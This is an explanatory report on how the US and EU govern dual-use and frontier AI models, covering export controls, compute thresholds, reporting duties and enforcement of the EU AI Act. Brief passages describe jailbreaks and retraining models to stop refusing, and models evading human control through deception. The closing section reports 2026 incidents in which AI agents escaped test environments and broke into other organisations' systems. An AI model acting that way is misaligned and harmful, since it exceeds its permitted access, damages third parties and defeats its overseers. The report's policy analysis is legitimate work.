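# How Governments Govern Dual-Use and Frontier AI Models

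## What dual-use and frontier mean, and what governments can control

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can write prose and software, answer questions and carry out research tasks when instructed in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable ones. The same model that helps a bank find flaws in its software can help a thief find them, and one that can explain virology to a medical student can also explain it to someone planning an attack. Since 2023, governments have tried to limit the harm without losing the benefit, using reporting rules, safety laws, export controls and private arrangements with the companies. They usually describe the models their rules cover as "dual-use" or "frontier". "Dual-use" already had two meanings before anyone applied it to AI, while "frontier" is a newer term and the models it refers to change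 every few months.

### Two older meanings of dual-use

In export control, dual-use items are those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of EU law. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms agreements, treats dual use as the normal condition of technology. Because the definition covers nearly everything if taken literally, officials work from lists of controlled items.

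The best-known international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Thirty-three countries approved the arrangement in 1996, and 42 now take part. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists the United States and Russia as members, but not China. Members decide by consensus, and each country applies the list through its own law. Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Several EU countries have responded with national lists for emerging technologies. Members still agreed in December 2025 to reword the controls on lasers and cameras and to remove certain temperature sensors from the list.

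The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines controlled items by their technical specifications. It covers a machine that lays composite tape for aircraft or missile structures if the machine coordinates five or more axes of movement, and a shaped explosive charge if it holds more than 90 grams of explosive in a casing at least 75 millimetres wide. The University of Manchester's *Who decides what is classed as dual use* explains to researchers that classification depends only on technical specifications, not on what the buyer plans to do with the item. General notes to the list exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain.

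Governments can also control goods that are not on any list. Under a 2003 understanding, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's best practices (2018), a government can inform an exporter that an unlisted item may go to a military user in a country under an arms embargo, and the exporter then needs permission. The US Commerce Department similarly uses "is-informed" letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a named item.

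Biologists use the term differently, to distinguish beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever the user is. Virginia Tech defines dual use research as legitimate work whose results people could use for good or harm. That definition is also broad, so US policy singles out "dual-use research of concern". The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* gives the 2024 wording: research whose results someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. Florida State University tells its scientists that research under this policy is suspended until the government revises or replaces the policy.

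Neither meaning settles whether a particular use is right. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, argue that the label only describes possible applications, and that it is a mistake to read "civilian" as good and "military" as bad. One of their examples, a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for blast injuries, is a military use that is hard to object to.

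### How developers make a model and how people use it

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. The developer has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge quantities of text and code, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this simple exercise produces surprisingly broad abilities. No engineer writes those abilities in one at a time, so nobody has a full list of them when training ends. In a shorter stage called post-training, the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

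Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Most companies with leading models keep the weights and sell remote access. Customers send prompts over the internet, and the company runs the model on its computers and sends back answers. The company can watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, and cannot recover the copies people have downloaded.

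Safeguards are measures meant to keep users from getting harmful answers from a model. They include refusals taught in post-training, separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and checks on who the customer is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can run the model without screening and retrain it until it stops refusing.

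Distillation is a slower way to get a similar result. A rival sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model on the answers, which passes on much of the ability at lower cost. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that distillation needs only remote access, but they go too far in concluding that arguments about publishing weights are futile. Distillation takes time, money and many prompts, any of which may expose the copier, while a download provides the whole model at once. Still, protecting the weights does not prevent rivals from copying some of the model's abilities.

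### Why an AI model fits neither meaning well

Wassenaar's criteria for choosing dual-use items make a good test. Under them, an item should be a major or key element in some military capability. Officials should also weigh whether countries outside the group can supply it, and whether member governments can control its export effectively and specify it clearly and objectively.

A general-purpose model may well be a key element in a military capability, but it can also serve as a tutor, a translator and a programmer's assistant. A control on the model affects all of these uses, whereas a control on shaped charges affects few innocent users. Strong models are also available from outside Wassenaar, since China is not a member and its companies publish them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, reports that the Qwen models of the Chinese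 company Alibaba are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Exports are also hard to police, because model weights can be copied perfectly and people can use a model remotely without transferring the file.

Specifying what to control is the worst of the difficulties. The maker of a tape-laying machine knows how many axes it has before selling it, but the maker of an AI model has to test it after training to learn what it can do. Dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice, which Anderljung and colleagues call the unexpected capabilities problem. A regulator could write an amount of training compute into a list, but Khlaaf and colleagues object that other developers have matched large models with far less of it. Regulators have no measure like the 90 grams, which is both easy to check and closely tied to danger. They can choose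 a figure that is easy to measure but loosely tied to danger, or an ability that matters but is hard to measure.

The biologists' meaning of dual-use fits AI models better, because it concerns harm whether or not the military is involved. The rules based on that meaning are harder to transfer. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), they cover certain pathogens and types of experiment at institutions that take federal money. A model is not an experiment, and the company that trains it may take no federal money. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that the experience of deciding which results are worrying may still carry over, though it acknowledges that the guidance has historically been about wet-lab work.

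### Frontier: a term that moves

In a July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks proposed "frontier AI" as a category for regulation. They defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. They also acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator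 to use, and suggested a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify candidates.

Governments took up the word "frontier" within weeks. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. As Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, these targeted models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the models that marked the frontier, among them OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The commitments that used that phrase therefore covered no model already on the market. In October a US executive order used and legally defined a different term, "dual-use foundation model". In November governments meeting in Britain returned to "frontier". The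 UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies it to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and to some of the narrow systems that the white paper had left out.

"Frontier" is a relative term, so the set of models it covers changes quickly. On 15 May 2026 Sexton counted seven frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Less than four weeks later Anthropic launched a stronger one, Fable 5. A model that drops behind the frontier remains just as useful to an attacker, and by then more people may have it. A law that covers only the current leaders will stop covering dangerous models once newer ones overtake them, while a law with a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more ordinary models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety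 and Governance* (2026), drafted mainly at Chinese institutions, defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold, and lets the boundary shift with a system's tools and permissions. That is a fair description of where the risk lies, but it gives companies no number they can use to check whether their models are covered.

### Where a government can act

Governments can intervene earliest by controlling hardware. Advanced chips are physical objects that officials can count and stop at a border. Khlaaf and colleagues trace such US controls back to the 1970s, when Washington restricted exports of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union. A government can also require developers to report large training runs, as the 2023 order did. The weakness of acting this early is that nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

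Once the model exists, officials can test it and require the company to protect the weights from theft. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models and works with some developers voluntarily. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand information and run evaluations. The evidence is better at this stage, though still patchy. RUSI reports that companies concede that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task and that results vary with the software around the model. That software can matter a good deal. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and the group's own tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

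The next stage is release, when a developer can publish everything, offer remote access, start with a small group or hold the model back. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text model, in stages in 2019 so that people could study its effects during the rollout. For years, companies alone made these decisions. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government preview of some models before anyone else sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered.

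Remote access allows finer control because use of a model can still be restricted to certain people after its release. Companies have given vetted security researchers access to versions unavailable to the public. Governments can also restrict who uses a model. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic ended up cutting off all its customers.

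Finally, a government can try to control what researchers publish about models or with their help, an area where the law is much older than the technology.

### Openness and secrecy

By the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful results from American universities. The Corson report of 1982, whose history the National Academies recount, concluded that for most university research the benefits of total openness outweighed the Soviet Union's near-term military gain. It left a small grey area where restrictions short of classification could apply if the research had a military use, the field moved quickly from basic science to application, publication would give adversaries a short-term military benefit, and only the United States or friendly countries held the knowledge. Some frontier AI research plausibly meets the conditions on military use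 and speed. The last condition is much harder to meet because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is also a frontier developer.

President Reagan's 1985 directive, NSDD-189, made it policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security required control. Later administrations reaffirmed it. But the directive covers federally funded research, and in general the government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and patent applications. A paper that an AI company funds itself will therefore usually fall outside both the directive and the government's power to classify.

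That leaves export controls, the legal tool most likely to reach a private AI laboratory. They can apply when someone shares controlled information with a foreign scientist, even inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. US citizens in the country can share the same information with each other freely. Export controls therefore restrict access by nationality in a field that depends on foreign talent.

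Security agencies have good reasons to want some secrecy. If defenders get a model first, they can fix weaknesses in software before attackers find them, and Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited access to their latest models for that purpose. Scientists need published methods and enough access for others to repeat the work. The two aims conflict, but secrecy can also harm security. RUSI argues that as models grow more sophisticated, independent evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks. It also warns that countries shut out of American models will turn to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, one of these Chinese models.

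### Present military uses

Khlaaf and colleagues object to the whole framing because they think the debate about dual-use AI has focused on its hypothetical use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has neglected armed forces' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that they say contributed to a heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledge that these are not foundation models, but argue that they set a precedent that commercial models are following. They cite, among other evidence, a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers find targets, and a defence contractor's product that writes targeting reports from public sources.

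They argue that the usual controls, such as compute thresholds and limits on publishing weights, don't address the personal data in a model's training material, which can be used for surveillance as readily as for advertising. They suggest that governments may need to remove personal data from training sets and keep military systems separate from commercial models. This would be very hard to do, and they call applying data restrictions to commercial models a "likely existential" challenge.

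Part of the objection is out of date. Policy now covers risks well beyond weapons of mass destruction, and the cyber abilities that led companies to restrict their models in 2026 were real. The complaint about surveillance and targeting has held up better. The World Internet Conference calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them from its study. Those uses did enter public debate in 2026, but through a dispute between a supplier, Anthropic, and its customer, the US Defense Department, over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

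## The 2023 US executive order and its definition of dual-use models

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order that gave federal agencies instructions on subjects from immigration to discrimination by algorithms. It created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", and directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on such models. A president can instruct agencies by executive order but needs an act of Congress to put duties on private companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

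### What made a model dual-use

The definition in section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) first requires that a model be trained on broad data, but the order does not define "broad". Text and code from across the internet would presumably qualify, while a collection of chest X-rays would not. The model "generally" uses self-supervision, such as next-word prediction, which needs no hand-labelled data. It must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and be useful in a wide range of contexts, which excludes specialised tools.

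A harmless chatbot could meet all of those conditions, so the definition adds that the model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, for example by retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The order gives three examples of the risks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets. Or it might evade human control through deception or concealment. The weapons and hacking examples fit the biologists' idea of dual use. Evading control needs no ill-intentioned user, and neither of the older meanings of dual use covers it.

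Under the definition's final clause, a model still qualified even if the company supplied it with safeguards against unsafe use, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests did not exempt it from the order.

The parameter count is the weakest part of the definition, because a distilled model with eight billion parameters would fall outside it no matter how dangerous the model was.

### The numbers 10^26 and 10^23

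The government wanted reports before training finished, when nobody could yet test a model for danger, so it needed a measure that companies could apply in advance. The order told the Commerce Secretary to define technical conditions for the models it covered, and set temporary ones until then. Under the temporary conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. Both figures are totals for the training run, whereas the threshold for computing clusters was a speed. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre, with fast internal connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

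The order contains no explanation of either training figure. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing where an official said the administration had set the larger figure to miss current models and probably catch the next generation. No model had crossed that threshold when Biden signed the order. The research organisation Epoch AI put GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, at about a fifth of it. The threshold was therefore a little beyond the frontier of late 2023, and nobody had found that models became dangerous at that level.

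Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary but accepted it as a stopgap. It linked the lower threshold for biology to the fear that AI, which had learned to predict how proteins fold, might also learn to predict how to make a virus more dangerous. A model trained mainly on DNA fits the order's definition poorly, because it has neither broad data nor a wide range of uses, but the order applied the reporting duty to such models anyway.

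The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the larger number on a podcast in 2024, asking, "What if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" (quoted in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*). His objection to the order fails because a company could train a model of any size as long as it reported it. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists made a better point when he told Henshall that companies might aim for the same performance with slightly less computing power to stay under the threshold.

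The first model known to have crossed the order's compute threshold was xAI's Grok 3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It was released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. No released model had exceeded the threshold when the order was issued in 2023, but Epoch AI projected that the same threshold would cover about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

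### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. The requirement had no end date. Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how they secured them. They had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what they had done about the problems. The order separately asked for a study of models with published weights, which the department delivered in 2024.

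The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. A separate provision, based on a different emergency law, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers.

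The order required companies to report test results but did not plainly order them to run tests, and it set no standard that a model had to pass. Its text is therefore narrower than the mandatory red-teaming that Understanding AI described. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a model did badly. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to stop such a model's release or even order the company to delete it.

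Commerce began by issuing a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the government had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results". LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from July 2024, notes that the department had published no further details of the requirements.

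In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone in the United States conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to notify the department each quarter. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The department would cover models trained mainly on biological data in a separate survey.

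The proposed rule repeated the order's definition, but the duty to notify depended only on the number of operations used in training. A company could therefore tell whether the rule covered it without first deciding whether its model was dangerous. The rule also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training, counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting it as one.

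The proposed rule seemed to impose a light burden. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. The rule had not been finalized when Trump revoked the order.

### The 2024 testing agreements

Under the reporting duty, companies would tell the government what they had found in their own tests, but the government relied on their consent to run tests itself. After Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public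 release, and work with it on research into measuring the models' capabilities and reducing the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that the agreements were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out other frontier companies. Still, the institute got direct access to the models without relying on the Defense Production Act, and using a model gives testers better evidence than reading the company's account of it.

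### Whether the order stretched a wartime law

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the president direct industry for national defence. More recently, presidents have used it to speed up the manufacture of ventilators and baby formula. Critics of the order objected that Biden was using a law for increasing production to supervise a technology.

The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records a March 2024 hearing on the subject. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, asked what test results had to do with defence production, and noted that the country was not at war. Mace argued that any AI emergency would not be temporary, so the new powers had no natural end. Twenty state attorneys general had written to the Commerce Secretary a month earlier, arguing that the Act allowed the government to promote production but not to act as a gatekeeper for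 new technology. Citing John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, Mace also warned that the reports would amount to a target list for foreign spies, held by a government with a poor record of protecting its data. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, later called on the Commerce Department to withdraw its proposed rule because it could stifle innovation and threaten companies' proprietary information.

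Defenders of the order can reply that the government was only asking for information, and the Defense Production Act gives them good support. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In its proposed rule, the Commerce Department argued that military suppliers would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure. LawAI considers the critics' main legal arguments dubious. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, also stresses that Biden used only the Act's information-gathering part. The part that can force companies to accept contracts is far more coercive, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly had it in mind when he threatened Anthropic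 in February 2026.

But some officials wanted more than information and seemed to have supervision in mind. The day after Biden signed the order, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC that companies would have to disclose their safety precautions so that the department could judge whether they were enough, and added that "we plan to hold these companies accountable". In *Chilson Testimony*, Chilson (2024) accepted that the president could order much of the information-gathering elsewhere in the order, but called the duties on private companies a misuse of the Act. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Chilson thought these duties would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks unrelated to production. The newspaper also reported that Democrats praised Biden for acting when Congress had not, which explains why he turned to an old law but does not make that law more suitable.

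Past practice partly supports the critics. LawAI found that earlier surveys under section 705 each covered an industry at a single moment, and that the department had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that even peacetime surveys of industry would intrude on private business. A single survey like the one in January 2024 therefore looks lawful. The case for permanent quarterly reports is weaker, particularly on subjects only loosely related to defence production, such as whether a model can copy itself.

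The order was revoked before any court ruled on the question. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the Act to require disclosure was "very aggressive", but that the companies were unlikely to sue because almost all of them were cooperating with the government anyway. He thought the government would have a weaker legal case if it used the Act against the developer of an unsafe model. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, similarly think that none of the Act's powers neatly covers forcing companies to submit the models themselves for vetting.

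### Revocation and what outlived it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service gives that order's title as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revocation ended the reporting duty and left the proposed rule without the order it was meant to carry out.

The order's definition remained in use after the order was revoked. NIST had already included it in its guidance on secure software development, and NIST's online glossary entry, *dual-use foundation model*, still gives the full wording, including the clause about safeguards. State legislators, starting in California, also adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in their own bills on frontier models.

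The AI Safety Institute also remained, though in 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its testing never depended on the reporting duty. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier wrote that the leading companies were still voluntarily giving it their models to test.

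## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU regulates advanced models through a statute, the AI Act of June 2024, so no single politician can revoke the rules. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and puts extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". Those duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

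### How a model enters the top tier

To fall under these rules, a model must first count as general-purpose. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a proxy. A model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to the Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. An earlier draft had suggested 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025).

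The top tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Unlike the 2023 US order, this definition names no dangerous abilities. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expects membership of the tier to change as the technology advances and society adapts to it.

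For models still in training, the Act falls back on compute, as the US order did. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US figure. Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, which may be well before training ends.

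In its notification, the company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. Under the guidelines, companies should base their arguments on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That should favour companies whose models are far less capable than the leading ones, and more models will be in that position as the leading ones improve.

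The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, the criteria include test results, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. For models that drive AI agents, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation lets the Commission apply the rules to a small but capable model that the threshold misses, but only if someone notices the model.

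The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Counting the models

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. They came from about a dozen developers, including Google, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The count excludes models released since then, so today's total must be considerably higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

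These figures are rough because many developers no longer publish the information outsiders need to calculate training compute. Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute was known. It put Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25, too close to the threshold for anyone but Mistral to say whether the model exceeds it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models in the tier and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

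The 2025 guidelines address two cases in which counting training compute could give the wrong result. When a company trains a large model but releases only a smaller, more efficient version, the smaller version still counts as general-purpose if the larger one met the test. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

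To reach the one-third threshold for GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier would need about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less. The Commission can still treat a modification that uses little compute as significant, because the guidelines call for case-by-case judgement, but the numerical test won't flag it. The guidelines aren't binding law, but the AI Office bases its enforcement on them, as CADE explains in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

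### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. An open licence doesn't exempt these models.

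Article 3 defines a "serious incident" narrowly, as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at another company's servers might qualify as harm to property, or as a breach of rights if personal data leaked, but a near miss would not.

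The Act says little about how to carry out these duties. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the top tier. As Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Code narrows systemic risk to four subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
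- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The Code also treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office can question it afterwards.

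Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

### Powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes the biggest developers.

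An information request is the mildest of these tools, and the Commission can send one without suspecting a violation. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, allows it to ask for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates a model, up to the level the company's own employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to the company over at least the previous twelve months.

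The same regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. Fines take longer, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing.

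It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, argued that such a small office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

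### Access for a regulator

RUSI contrasts the EU's approach with the US executive order of June 2026, whose threshold is classified. In the EU, a company can read the articles under which the AI Office may request access, and can see who may carry out the tests. RUSI also reports that labs are reluctant to grant that access because the AI Office is a regulator. A flaw that the office finds could become evidence for a fine.

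Events in the spring of 2026 fit the complaint. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to fine their developers, had been able to test Mythos directly. Anthropic may have had other reasons for not giving the Commission access, however. When journalists asked the Commission how it would keep such a model secure, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

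Since August, the Commission has had a legal right to access models without a company's invitation, but that right doesn't settle how much access a good test needs. The Code of Practice asks companies to give independent evaluators "appropriate access" but, as RUSI points out, doesn't define the term.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first enforcement effort concerns incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. At the end of July, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

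On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

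The Commission asked about the incidents in October and sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

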